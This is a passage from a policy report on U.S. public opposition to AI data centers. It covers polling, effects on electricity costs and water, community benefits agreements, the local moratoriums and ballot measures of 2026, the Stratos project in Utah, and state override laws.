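If that's right, the race argument has a weakness as a case for a data center, because it ties the building to AI, the use people like least. The argument also usually comes from sources that few people find credible. In Escalent's survey, 15% rated data center companies a credible source on the subject, and federal agencies did no better. Independent energy experts got 30%, as did environmental and community organizations. Nor will residents who distrust technology executives be reassured to hear that those executives need to win. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026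 midterms* calls data centers a "convenient proxy" for larger debates, including those about the executives' wealth and political connections.

The Salata Institute concluded from a Harvard survey that Americans judge data centers as they judge other big industrial projects. The survey compared people's support for a data center with the effects they expected it to have on electricity prices, pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. People who expected lower electricity prices were 36 points more likely to support one than people who expected higher prices. When Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed the survey, accounted for the other expectations, the link with prices shrank by about half. Expected quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other expectation.

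The two universities' results conflict less than they appear to. Harvard's list of factors didn't include views of AI, so its analysis couldn't have found them important. "Quality of life" is also a broad phrase, and someone who dislikes a project for any reason will probably expect it to make life worse. The Harvard survey also came first, when opposition was much lower, and quality of life has since become a more common complaint. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that the share of Americans who think data centers are mostly bad for nearby residents' quality of life rose from 30% in January to 49% in August, the largest increase among the five effects in the survey.

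However, distrust of AI can't explain why opposition has grown so fast. Annenberg found that opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points between spring and summer, while views of AI's effect on the country barely changed. Heavy AI users were much less gloomy about AI than nonusers, but they were almost as likely to oppose a local data center (60% against 64%). Dislike of the industry may explain why data centers are less popular than warehouses, but the rise in opposition since 2025 more likely comes from what people have learned, or think they have learned, about the buildings.

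If people do judge the industry along with the building, loosening AI rules could make data centers harder to build, which would be a problem for anyone who cites the race to argue for both. In a June poll by the AI Policy Institute, 57% of likely voters wanted to keep a data center out of their community when no AI-specific rules were attached, compared with 38% when safety rules were attached (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*, 2026). Pointing out that a project has no safeguards surely makes it sound worse, so the true effect is probably smaller than this 19-point gap.

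Opponents are the most likely to act on their views. In a May poll of 1,000 adults, 40% would consider signing a petition against a data center in their community and 26% would consider speaking against it at a meeting, while 9% would consider speaking for it, according to Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026). Far fewer will turn up, but local officials can expect to hear mostly from opponents.

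### Support in other countries

The United States has more at stake in the AI race than almost any other country, but its public is among the least supportive of building data centers for it. Public First's survey of 15 large countries, which also asked who was the dominant AI superpower, found that 26% of Americans supported building more AI data centers, the lowest share of any country surveyed. Support was highest in Nigeria, at 74%, and India, at 65%, according to TechInformed's *U.S. citizens most opposed to data centers, poll finds*.

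Neither Nigeria nor India is close to overtaking the leaders in frontier AI, so people there probably want data centers for other reasons, such as jobs, investment and better internet services. The two countries have also had fewer disputes over data centers. Americans might become more willing to build them if they saw similar benefits, which would fit the slightly higher scores for taxes and jobs in the Rainey Center's test.

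Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) calls the opposition "uniquely American" for now. That exaggerates the difference in support, since Daily Caller News Foundation's *Americans Really Don’t Want New AI Data Centers, Poll Suggests* puts support in Britain, Germany and France at only about 30%. Public First attributes much of the American difference to Democrats. In the Rainey Center's poll, Democrats were also much less willing than Republicans to put building data centers in the United States ahead of local concerns.

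## What data centers cost their neighbors, and which terms change minds

Data centers have helped raise electricity costs in the largest U.S. grid region, but probably not yet nationwide. Their effects on water, noise and taxes vary by location, and the centers create few permanent jobs. Many people who oppose a data center near home tell pollsters they would accept one on better terms, especially if their bills didn't rise. Some rules on data centers might therefore help the United States build them faster, although the evidence comes from surveys rather than real projects.

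### How a large new customer can raise other people's bills

Electricity bills cover the costs of power plants, the high-voltage lines that carry power across a region, and local wires. A large data center can raise all of these costs.

The best evidence concerns power plants and comes from PJM Interconnection, which manages the grid for 66 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. PJM holds auctions to buy capacity, a plant owner's commitment that the plant will be available when demand is highest. Every winning plant gets the same price, roughly what the most expensive winner asked for. Extra demand can therefore raise the price of all the capacity PJM buys, including what it would have bought anyway.

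Suppose a region buys 100 units of capacity at $10 each, for $1,000. A data center then needs five more units, and the cheapest available plant charges $15 per unit. All 105 units now cost $15 each. The data center pays $75, while everyone else pays $1,500, or 50% more for the same service.

PJM's capacity price rose from $29 per megawatt per day for the year that began in June 2024 to $270 for the year after, and it has hit a cap in every auction since. (A megawatt can supply several hundred homes.) In July 2026, PJM bought 138,318 megawatts for the year beginning in June 2028 (PJM Interconnection, *PJM Capacity Auction Procures 138,318 MW of Generation Resources*, 2026). Customers will pay the highest price the rules allow for that capacity, yet the region fell further short of the reserves it wants (Howland, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*, 2026).

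PJM's independent market monitor attributes $6.3 billion of the cost of the July auction to data centers, along with nearly half of the $63.6 billion total for the last four auctions (Howland (2026), *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). The $6.3 billion comes to about $95 per PJM resident for the year. Households won't pay all of that, because businesses buy more than half of the electricity and data centers pay for their own capacity.

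Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) dispute the monitor's explanation. In *Full of Cold Air*, they mainly blame PJM's auction rules and forecasts for a rise of about 20% in the region's power bills. They estimate that errors in PJM's model will have cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells data on electricity and data centers. Both explanations could be partly right, because a forecasting error costs much more once data centers have made capacity scarce.

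A data center that uses several hundred megawatts also needs substations and often new high-voltage lines. PJM spreads part of the cost of its largest lines over the whole region, so households in one state can pay for lines that mainly serve data centers in another. UCLA's *Introducing POWERLESS*, which presents a student's case study of Loudoun County, Virginia, attributes the county's rising rates almost entirely to data centers. That probably overstates their role, because an outdated grid and storm and wildfire protection also raise bills, as Axios notes. But Loudoun has the largest concentration of data centers in the world, so their effect on the cost of lines should be easiest to see there.

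State regulators then decide how to divide a utility's costs among households, shops and factories. If they base each group's share on last year's electricity use while the utility is building for new data centers, households will pay for equipment that the data centers will use.

### A $500 million upgrade

Suppose a utility spends $500 million on lines and substations for one data center and recovers the money over 20 years. Ignoring interest, it must collect $25 million a year. If one million customers share that equally, each pays $25 a year, or about $2.08 a month.

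If the utility charges the data center for the upgrade instead, the other customers pay nothing and the data center pays about $2.08 million a month. It can probably afford this, because a data center that uses 500 megawatts around the clock, at seven cents a kilowatt-hour, already spends about $307 million a year on electricity. The upgrade would add about 8%.

The outcome also depends on how long the data center stays. If it closes after five years, it will have paid $125 million, and the utility will still have to recover $375 million. Unless a contract makes the company keep paying, each of the million customers will owe $25 a year for the remaining 15 years, for equipment they may not need. The University of Florida describes a similar fear that an AI bubble could leave behind unfinished projects and bankrupt electricity providers.

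Ohio's regulators addressed that risk in 2025 by approving terms that require large new data centers in one utility's area to pay for at least 85% of the electricity they said they would need, for up to 12 years, even if they use less.

### How the same customer can lower bills

A utility has to pay for its existing lines and substations however much electricity people use. When a data center helps to pay for them, everyone else can pay less. For the other customers,

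change in yearly bill = (*C* − *R*) / *N*

where *C* is the yearly cost that the data center adds to the system, *R* is what it pays toward the system's costs, and *N* is the number of other customers. In the example, *C* is $25 million. If the data center pays $40 million a year toward the grid, bills fall by $15 each. If it negotiates a discount and pays only $10 million, they rise by $15.

Data centers are most likely to lower bills where the grid has spare capacity, because *C* is then small. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found that states where electricity use grew faster between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases. This is good evidence that growth can limit price increases, but the study covers all growth in electricity use, not just growth from data centers, and its period ended before PJM's higher capacity prices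 took effect.

*What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) cites a report by the consulting firm Charles River Associates, which found that data centers had not yet driven up electricity prices nationally but had some link to higher prices in PJM. National prices rose 6.7% in 2025, faster than inflation, partly because of extreme weather and repairs to old equipment.

The pattern may change as spare capacity runs out. Virginia's legislative auditors concluded in December 2024 that data centers were paying their share of costs, but estimated that further growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, before inflation. Virginians therefore have more reason to worry about their bills than people in regions with idle power plants.

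### Water, noise and land

The Iowa site in the Caltech survey used 11.5 million gallons of water in a month, about as much as 1,300 households using 300 gallons a day each. That would noticeably reduce the water available to a small desert town but hardly affect the supply of a city on a large river.

Many data centers cool their chips by evaporating water. Others circulate the same water in a closed loop, and the Rainey Center told voters in its poll that many facilities reuse their water for up to ten years. Closed loops use less water but usually need more electricity for chilling. The Cooper Center (2026), a research group at the University of Virginia, finds that cooling is becoming more efficient but still substantially affects water sources around the Great Lakes.

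Noise comes mainly from cooling fans, which run day and night, and from tests of backup generators. Most of the public evidence is neighbors' complaints, which show that some people suffer from the noise, but not how many or how far away they live. Distance, walls and quieter fans all reduce the noise, so it is one of the easier harms for a permit to limit.

Data centers can also take up a lot of land. The Spokesman-Review describes a shelved $1 billion project that would have covered 515 acres, about four fifths of a square mile. In the Rainey Center's poll, 51% of voters said data centers use too much land that should go to housing, farming or open space, while 26% called them a legitimate use of land.

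Living near a data center doesn't necessarily turn people against new ones. In POLITICO's January 2026 poll, 53% of people who lived within a mile of a data center would support a new one nearby, compared with 31% of those at least 20 miles away. This may be partly because city dwellers, who more often live near data centers, mind new buildings less, and because people who hated living near one have moved away. In Virginia, which has had data centers for a long time, opposition has grown.

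Harm to a landscape is also hard to express in dollars. Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed the Harvard survey, told the Salata Institute that people are asking "what it will feel like to live next to one."

### Taxes and jobs

Virginia exempts data center investments from sales tax, an exemption worth $1.9 billion in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Data centers: Part of the problem or part of the solution?* That year, Loudoun County collected almost $1 billion in property taxes on data centers. The exemption comes to a little over $200 per Virginian, and the county's revenue to more than $2,000 per Loudoun resident. Loudoun therefore benefits greatly from data centers, but taxpayers elsewhere in the state may not.

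The exemption's cost to Virginia depends on what companies would have done without it. If they would have built in the state anyway, Virginia gave up $1.9 billion in tax and gained no data centers in return. It lost little if they would have gone to Ohio, because it could not have collected most of that tax anyway.

Even in Loudoun, where data center revenue has helped keep property taxes down, 51% of voters think data centers make their tax bills worse. Rising house values, cited by a resident quoted in The Spokesman-Review, may be part of the explanation. A homeowner's bill can go up with the value of the house even while the county cuts the tax rate.

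Virginians' support for the tax breaks has fallen from 61% to 37%. The Commonwealth Times' *Virginians believe data center are not ‘good neighbors’* (2026) reports a July 2026 poll in which more than 70% of the state's voters opposed the exemptions and nearly eight in ten wanted data centers to pay extra fees.

Data centers employ many people during construction but few afterwards. Virginia's auditors found that a typical building of 250,000 square feet needs about 1,500 workers at the height of construction and about 50 once it is running. Some promoters promise far more, including the investor Kevin O'Leary, who has said that a campus planned in Utah would bring 2,000 long-term jobs. When the think tank Third Way showed a focus group of 100 swing voters a clip of O'Leary making that case, most sided with Tucker Carlson, who argued against it (Sagatelova and Becker (2026), *What's in It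 for Me?*).

The University of Virginia's experiment suggests how much jobs matter. In it, 809 adults each rated one of four facilities within 10 miles of home. According to Cole (2026), in *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers*, about a third of those who rated a warehouse brought up jobs without prompting, all favorably. Only 15% of those who rated a data center mentioned jobs, and a fifth of those who did were skeptical.

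People also expected a data center to do more for the country than for their state, and more for their state than for their town. Their answers about the other three facilities did not follow this pattern. Respondents thought data centers would benefit the nation almost as much as nuclear plants. They seem to accept part of the race argument but to doubt that the benefits will reach them.

### An extra $10 a month, or $10,000

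POLITICO asked people who were open to a local data center whether they would still support it if their energy bills rose. At an extra $10 a month, support halved. At $25, 39% supported it and 48% were opposed, and at $50 opposition reached almost 60%. Most of the drop in support came with the first $10, which suggests that many people object to paying anything for someone else's data center.

In the worked example, a $500 million upgrade cost each customer only about $2 a month. Upgrades would have to total $2.4 billion to cost each customer $10 a month, but rising capacity prices also add to bills, and the auditors' estimate for Virginia starts above $10.

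In June 2026, the National Security Institute at the University of Virginia asked 2,642 people who did not support a local data center how large a one-time tax rebate, paid to every resident, would make them support it. The median answer was $10,000, and 22% said they would need more than $1 million.

The institute worked out the cost for a county of median size. With about 24,000 residents,

24,000 × $10,000 = $240 million

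That is 24% of the cost of the $1 billion project above and would probably make it unprofitable. For a $10 billion campus, it is 2.4%, and starting a year earlier might save more than that.

A developer could also win a majority for less. Supporters, about 17% of the sample, need no payment. If $10,000 satisfied half of the rest, total support would be about 58%. *Data Center Public Sentiment*, an unsigned analysis of 2,523 responses that seem to come from the same survey, counts supporters as asking for $0, which lowers the median request to $5,000. At that price, a developer could win the support of half the county's residents for $120 million.

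Neither figure reliably shows what people would accept in practice, because respondents had no real offer in front of them and some may have been bargaining or protesting. One answered with a number more than 300 digits long, so the average is meaningless and only the median is useful. The $10,000 median would cover an extra $10 a month for 83 years, so non-supporters apparently want compensation for much more than their bills.

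Payments also wouldn't win over everyone. A project can proceed without the 22% who want more than $1 million, but some of them may be the people who attend every hearing or go to court. The median amount people wanted rose with income, from $10,000 for households earning under $75,000 to $50,000 for those earning over $150,000. A developer trying to minimize payments would therefore choose poor, thinly populated counties, where residents might reasonably object to living with the noise for a fifth of what richer households would be paid.

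### Investments and community benefits agreements

Developers more often offer to invest in a community than to send its residents checks. To find out which investments the public prefers, the National Security Institute ran a randomized experiment that asked people for their views before and after they read one of four versions of a proposal. The institute's October overview describes the experiment but doesn't report which investment did best.

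Other surveys rely on what people say about themselves. They mostly find that protection from costs matters more than extra benefits:

- In a survey by Zencity, a firm that measures public opinion for local governments, 86% said the effect on water was important to whether they would support a data center, and 85% said the same of electricity costs. Jobs (65%) and tax revenue (61%) mattered less, according to Route Fifty's *Water, electricity remain major data center concerns, survey says* (2026).
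- Three quarters of respondents to another survey would be more supportive if developers offset residents' costs instead of raising them (Fernandez (2026), *People against data centers are really opposed to a 'bad bargain'*).
- In a survey described in T&D World's *Utilities Can Help Close the Public Knowledge Gap on Data Centers*, 54% would be more supportive if they had a guarantee that rates would not rise.

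These figures have the same weakness as the scores for the China argument, because people who already support data centers can also say that a guarantee makes them more supportive. In Third Way's more sober polling, 43% supported building data centers in their state and 41% were opposed when the question specified that the centers would use no water and pass on no electricity costs. Good terms may bring support roughly level with opposition, but not to a comfortable majority.

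A community benefits agreement is a contract in which a developer promises a community jobs, payments or infrastructure in return for being able to build there. In the Rainey Center's May poll, 66% of voters wanted to require one before construction begins. A court can enforce the contract, but usually only for the parties that signed it. If the county is the only other party, residents may have to rely on officials who supported the project from the start to enforce it.

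NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, gives an example of what a developer might offer. Amazon agreed to pay the full cost of electric service and grid connection for a new campus. It also supported a project to save about 100 million gallons of irrigation water a year, and the county received more than $1 million toward a gathering space at its fairgrounds.

In a county of 24,000 people, $1 million is about $42 per person, a tiny fraction of what the Virginia survey's respondents asked for. The promise to pay for the grid connection is probably worth much more to residents. But it doesn't protect them from higher capacity prices, which the campus can raise just by using electricity.

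### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On March 4, 2026, several large data center developers signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House's urging. They promised to cover the full cost of the new power generation they need. According to TechSpot, they also promised to support grid upgrades and negotiate with local utilities.

The pledge is voluntary and not legally enforceable. Even a company that keeps its promise to pay for a new power plant could raise its neighbors' bills until the plant opens, because plants usually take years to build, while capacity prices can rise as soon as PJM expects the extra demand.

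State regulators can do what the pledge can't because they set utility rates. In 2025 Oregon became one of the first states to require separate electricity prices for data centers, and Axios reports that others are following. In the summer of 2026, PJM asked federal regulators to approve an extra "backstop" auction to fill its shortage. It expects that data center demand could grow by 70 gigawatts by 2038, about half the capacity it bought in July. PJM said the plan would succeed only if states protected their retail customers from cost shifts (Howland (2026), *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*), so five months after the pledge, that protection still depended mainly on the states.

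In May, the Rainey Center found that only 9% of voters knew about the signing of the pledge. After reading a description, 56% supported it and 14% opposed it. But 61% wanted Congress to make it binding law, and just 15% thought the voluntary promise was enough. The Rainey Center favors building data centers, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the demand for a law.

The description may have lowered support among Democrats because it attributed the pledge to President Trump. In POLITICO's January poll, 49% of Kamala Harris voters supported building more data centers, but only 28% did when the question described the plan as a push by Trump to develop AI.

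Distrust of developers helps explain why people want a law. Cole reports that respondents rated data center developers as more likely than the builders of warehouses, nuclear plants or landfills to break promises and distort facts. People who believe that have little reason to rely on a developer's voluntary pledge, however generous its terms.

### Safety rules as part of the bargain

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll found that attaching AI safety rules to a local data center, a term unrelated to bills or water, reduced opposition and more than doubled support.

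| | Allow it | Keep it out | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI-specific rules | 21% | 57% | 22% |
| AI safety rules | 47% | 38% | 15% |

When the institute asked people to choose between the two versions, 74% preferred the one with safety rules and 6% the one without.

The result helps the institute's campaign for a more cautious approach to AI, and mentioning missing safeguards probably exaggerated the shift. A fairer test would give half the sample a plain description of a data center and the other half the same description plus the rules.

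Still, a safety rule for AI models doesn't reduce a data center's noise or water use. So if even half of the shift is real, many people are judging the technology inside the building, as the University of Virginia's researchers also concluded. A county can limit noise in a building permit, but it can do little about the technology, because rules on how companies test their models have to come from a state or from Congress.

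### When a rule speeds up building

People who make the race argument judge a rule by how much delay it causes. For data centers, they should also count the time a company loses when a community refuses a project.

Suppose a developer has a 40% chance of being refused a permit, and each refusal delays the project by 12 months while the developer finds another site. The expected delay is 4.8 months. A law then requires a community benefits agreement, which takes two months to negotiate. If the agreement cuts the chance of refusal to 20%, the expected delay is 2 + 2.4 = 4.4 months, and the law speeds up building slightly. If it cuts the chance only to 30%, the expected delay is 5.6 months, and the law slows building down.

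These numbers are invented, and the surveys can't provide real ones, because someone who tells a pollster that a rate guarantee would help may still vote no. But a poll in Chalfant (2026), *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*, suggests that companies can soften support for statewide bans on new data centers by promising to pay for electricity and limit environmental damage. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Key Considerations for Data Center Development* (2026), which draws on meetings with more than 150 participants, warns that developers could lose their "social license", the public's willingness to put up with them.

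Some people who want the United States to win the AI race also want stricter terms for data center developers. Sagatelova and Becker argue that keeping the American lead requires more data centers, and that nearby households should not have to bear the cost. The Rainey Center recommends binding commitments on electricity costs. The two goals are compatible because a rule that wins local consent can make a Chinese lead less likely.

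Popular rules don't always have this effect. In the Rainey Center's poll, 48% wanted residents to have the main say through a public vote, and only 9% wanted the federal government to have it. With opposition at its 2026 level, a vote would probably stop many projects, whatever the terms. A requirement that every data center bring its own power plant could also cause long delays if manufacturers can't deliver the equipment.

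Charging data centers for the lines and substations they need is the safest choice for someone who wants to build quickly. It would add perhaps 8% to the data center's electricity bill in the example, take little extra time, and remove one of residents' most common objections.

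## Local refusals and attempts to override them

Hundreds of American towns and counties restricted data centers in 2026, usually by pausing new applications, and voters chose limits in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject. These refusals have probably slowed the growth of national AI capacity very little so far, because most projects went ahead or could move elsewhere. A long pause in a state as important to the industry as Texas could slow it much more.

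### Restrictions in 445 counties

On March 3, 2026, the city council of Birmingham, Alabama, voted unanimously for a typical data center moratorium. The city would stop taking applications for facilities of 20 megawatts or more for 180 days, but two projects already seeking permits could continue under the old rules.

Miklian (2026), in *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, counted 603 moratoriums and other local restrictions in 445 counties between January 2017 and October 2026. Local governments adopted 534 of them in 2026. About one county in seven has had at least one restriction, though often only in a single city or township.

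Miklian, of the University of Oslo, began with 2,191 data center projects from four public sources, counting all phases of a campus as one project. Miklian then matched projects to restrictions by county and month. Each county's actions could then be compared before and after a developer announced a project, and with those of counties that had no project.

More than half of the counties that adopted a restriction (256 of 445) had no recorded project. Most were presumably acting in advance, but some may have known about a project that the sources missed, since developers often negotiate in secret before an announcement. Counties with a recorded project were still nearly three times as likely to adopt a restriction as those without one (27% against 10%).

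The database of restrictions may exaggerate the jump in 2026. Its compilers searched systematically only from May to July of that year, so they could easily have missed older restrictions that had expired, and they marked 234 of the 603 records for further checking. But the database lists only 58 restrictions for 2025, and a ninefold increase is too large to come mainly from gaps in the records.

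### The first six months after an announcement

A county was most likely to adopt its first restriction in the month a developer announced a project or the five months after it:

| Time since announcement | First restrictions | Increase in the monthly chance of a first restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Months 0 to 5 | 33 | 1.76 percentage points |
| Months 6 to 11 | 9 | 0.38 points |
| Month 12 onward | 12 (up to month 24) | 0.49 points |

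The increases are relative to counties that, in the same calendar month, had no project or had one that was not yet announced. An extra 1.76 percentage points a month is large, because only about one county in 1,000 adopted a first restriction in a given month across the whole period. The timing also makes sense, because a council can refuse a project before it issues permits, but a permit usually gives the developer a right to build under the rules in force when it was issued.

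However, most announcements did not lead to a quick restriction. The 33 early adopters made up about one in eight of the 274 counties in this comparison, though some counties had not yet had six months to act because their projects were so recent.

### Neighboring counties and local news

Miklian also tested whether restrictions spread between counties where the same opposition group was active. In the three months after one such county acted, a neighbor adopted its first restriction in five of 54 county-months (one county observed for one month). The usual rate in this part of the study was about one in 900 county-months.

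That apparently huge effect rests on five cases. After accounting for the state, the month and other differences, the estimated increase was 5.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 12.7. The interval includes zero, so the data are consistent with the abstract's "strong proximity spillover effect" but don't establish it.

The records of opposition groups are even weaker. Language models checked source excerpts for 100 of these records and rated the named group as fully supported in seven and partially supported in ten. A group might also choose to work in places that were about to restrict data centers anyway.

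Restrictions probably spread in some places. In July 2026 Iowa Public Radio reported that Linn County had paused new data center applications, and seven weeks later the city of Waterloo, in another county, adopted its own pause. But Waterloo residents had another reason to want one, because they had learned that the city had already offered a developer tax breaks and land for one dollar.

Local news helps residents find out about a project in time. By the month a project entered the records, journalists had reported on it in 60% of counties with at least three news outlets and 40% of those with fewer. In 15 counties, reporters gave the date of a hearing or vote a median of 12 days ahead, and residents took part in 11 of those counties.

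Coverage didn't make a restriction noticeably more likely, though. In the five months after the announcement month, 11 of 82 counties with coverage adopted one, compared with 10 of 82 without. Residents may have used what they learned to ask for better terms instead, or they may have lost the vote.

### Whether a restriction stops construction

Developers had started building 16% of projects in counties that adopted a restriction within six months of the project's announcement, compared with 47% of other projects. Most of that gap is misleading because 86 of the 110 projects in the first group were announced in 2026, so developers had at most ten months to start building them.

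When Miklian compared projects of similar size announced in the same month, the gap fell to eight percentage points, with an interval from 17 points fewer starts to two points more. Early restrictions may well reduce construction, but this comparison can't establish that they do. It also doesn't show that early restrictions work better than late ones, as the study's introduction claims, because the comparison group includes both projects restricted late and projects never restricted.

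The study found that developers had started a larger share of projects where organized opposition was recorded before the restriction, the reverse of what Miklian expected. They had started 17 of the 71 projects with a recorded protest or other action, compared with one of the 39 without.

One explanation is that people often organize only after a developer has applied for a permit, when the project may already be exempt from a moratorium. Independence, Missouri, for example, paused new applications but exempted a data center by the company Nebius that was already under review. The study still counts that project as restricted. It also counts any project in a county where a different town adopted a restriction, even though one town's rules don't apply in another.

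Developers canceled 24 of the 110 projects. The restriction came before the cancellation in only eight of these cases, in the same month in six, and after it in ten. In those ten, the restriction can't have caused the cancellation, although the opposition that led to the restriction might have.

### What voters decided in November 2026

The side that wanted limits on data centers won all 42 ballot questions in November 2026, as Miklian's detailed results correctly show. Miklian's abstract wrongly states that voters rejected all 42 data center proposals. Voters approved 29 of them, which were proposals to restrict data centers or to endorse restrictions.

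Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, gives a different count for Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections:

| | Miklian | Ballotpedia |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 42 | 41 |
| States | 8 | 10 |
| Voters approved limits or a statement of opposition | 29 | 27 |
| Voters rejected a permission or a statement of support | 13 | 13 |
| Voters rejected limits | 0 | 1 |

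The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, which Miklian probably left out because its measure covered all large industrial projects, not just data centers. But Miklian found more questions in fewer states, so the two lists must also differ in other ways.

Harwood's voters rejected, by 325 to 105, a measure that would have required an independent technical review and a public hearing before the city approved a large project. Greenwood (2026) reports that the mayor objected that the reviews would be too expensive for a small city. The article also reports that the vote didn't affect the multibillion-dollar data center Applied Digital was already building there, so its headline, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, is too strong. *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (Minot Daily News, 2026) reports that supporters of the measure blamed their defeat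 on a campaign against it.

The other 40 measures did very different things:

- Five banned data centers completely, and 12 banned only some of them, such as those above a certain size.
- Three towns in Maine adopted six-month moratoriums.
- Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that would use more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day.
- Perry, Ohio, will require financial guarantees from developers of very large data centers who want certain tax breaks.
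- Wilmington, Ohio, rejected four proposals to rezone land from residential to industrial use, which would have allowed data centers there.
- Nine measures were advisory, seven asking voters to support data centers and two asking them to express opposition.

Ohio held 21 of the 41 US ballot votes on data centers. In Piqua, a city of 20,000 where Meta plans a data center of up to 1.4 gigawatts, residents removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed the project (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Piqua also passed an outright ban (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

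Support for limits ranged from 60% to 88%, and it crossed party lines. Three quarters of the places that Miklian could match to presidential results had voted for Trump in 2024. Limits received 80% support in Trenton, Ohio, where Trump won 77% of the two-party vote, and 82% in Granville, Ohio, where Kamala Harris won 65%.

The places that voted were not a random sample of the country. *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026) reports that 31 of the 38 measures scheduled or already decided by September came from citizens' petitions, usually because a project was nearby. Still, the median vote for limits was 77%, and 76% of voters in a national exit poll said they would oppose a data center in their community, so these places may not be unusual.

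Clarksville, Arkansas, broke the pattern. The city had two votes on financing for a data center already under construction, and on December 1 its voters approved up to $55 billion in bonds, according to *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (Platt, 2026). In deals of this kind, the city typically owns the property on paper and leases it to the company, which repays the bonds and makes agreed payments in place of property tax.

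McCauley (2026) points out in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* that Clarksville's residents were voting on bonds, not on whether to have a data center. If they had rejected the bonds, the town might have lost some benefits without stopping the data center. With these two votes, the side favoring limits had won 46 of the year's 49 measures. Two more votes were due later in December, on a 180-day moratorium in Hollis, Maine, and on a ban on data centers of 25 megawatts or more in Mandan, North Dakota.

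### The Stratos project in Utah

In spring 2026, the investor Kevin O'Leary's company proposed Stratos, one of the largest data center campuses in the country, in the empty Hansel Valley of Box Elder County, Utah. O'Leary has often argued on television that the United States must build data centers quickly to keep up with China. The company's partner is the Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA), a state body created to develop land connected with military bases. The campus would use groundwater and include gas-fired power plants that could eventually generate nine gigawatts.

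The county commissioners approved two resolutions in May that let the project proceed. Many residents objected, worried about water and the environment. In early June, state Senate President Stuart Adams demanded a much smaller project, and O'Leary agreed to cut 20,000 acres (Harris, 2026, *Kevin O’Leary says he’ll shrink the Box Elder data center*). The cut was about half the site (Thurgood, 2026, *Kevin O'Leary agrees to cut the Stratos data center's size in half*). O'Leary blamed the opposition on misinformation.

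The nonprofit Alliance for a Better Utah and five anonymous residents also sued the officials who had approved the plan (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit claims MIDA and Box Elder County violated rights*). Another group tried to put the commissioners' decisions to a public vote in November and sued after the county rejected its petition. In August the county and O'Leary asked a judge to dismiss that second lawsuit (Winslow, 2026, *O'Leary, Box Elder County ask for dismissal of lawsuit over citizen referendum*).

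The referendum case depends on whether state law makes the county's approval "irrevocable" and whether the commissioners' decisions were "administrative" (Banta, 2026, *A fight over one word*). Voters can generally overturn a local government's new laws by referendum, but not its administrative decisions, which apply existing law to a particular case. Neither legal question involves China, so the race argument can't settle the case for either side.

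There was no vote on Stratos in November. As of October 1, the date of the latest full account, KSL's *Box Elder County data center plans quietly edging ahead*, three lawsuits were pending, and the company was still designing the power plants and preparing a new application for water rights. Its chief executive, Paul Palandjian, denied reports that the project was on hold.

By then the company had promised that the first phase would generate no more than 1.5 gigawatts and that the finished campus would use under 900,000 gallons of water a day on average. That is about 27 million gallons a month, a little over twice as much as the Iowa site in the Caltech survey, but the campus might use dozens of times as much electricity. The water promise is credible only if Stratos uses cooling that needs far less water for each unit of electricity. Palandjian said the company would report its withdrawals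 every year under a new state law, so residents will eventually be able to check.

The opponents have won a smaller site and better terms, but not a vote. The company offered the largest concession only after a state leader demanded it. Supporters of the race argument might say that local concerns should change a nationally important project like this one instead of stopping it. But residents elsewhere have less reason to accept a first offer if they think refusing it will produce a better one.

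### How a state can overrule a town

Cities and counties get their powers from the state, so the legislature can take back control of land use or put a project under a state body such as MIDA. Miklian found 438 state bills on data centers, most of them active in 2025 or 2026. Some of the 438 concern this division of power between state and local government.

The most far-reaching early override was West Virginia's House Bill 2014, passed in 2025, which bars counties and cities from applying zoning, noise and similar rules to large data centers that the state has certified. It also sends most of the property tax from those projects to the state and other counties, leaving about 30% for the county where the data center stands. The law makes projects easier to approve but less beneficial to their neighbors. If residents oppose data centers because the benefits go elsewhere, as surveys suggest,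 the law could strengthen their opposition.

In Texas, counties generally have no zoning power outside cities, so residents who want a pause on data centers have to persuade the state. They had some success on September 21, 2026, when Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, told the state's environmental regulator to halt permits for data centers, according to Stanciuc. Data centers with their own gas turbines or large backup generators usually need an air permit, so halting permits can delay a project even when the state has no power over its location.

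Abbott still lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had campaigned for a moratorium. Stanciuc describes her plan as a pause that would end once lawmakers had acted on property rights, air quality, water and the power supply, which they could do in a session that runs until mid-2027. James Talarico, who won a US Senate seat in Texas, wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, though that decision belongs to the state legislature. The exemption will cost a projected $3.3 billion, according to Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*.

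In April 2026, Maine's legislature passed a pause on data centers of 20 megawatts or more, lasting until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills did not oppose a pause in general, but she vetoed this one because it had no exemption for a project planned at a closed paper mill in the town of Jay. The three Maine towns that voted on their own pauses in November adopted them.

### What the federal government can do

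The federal government has no general power over where companies build on private land, but it can speed up its own permits, offer its own land, and set some of the rules for the electricity grid.

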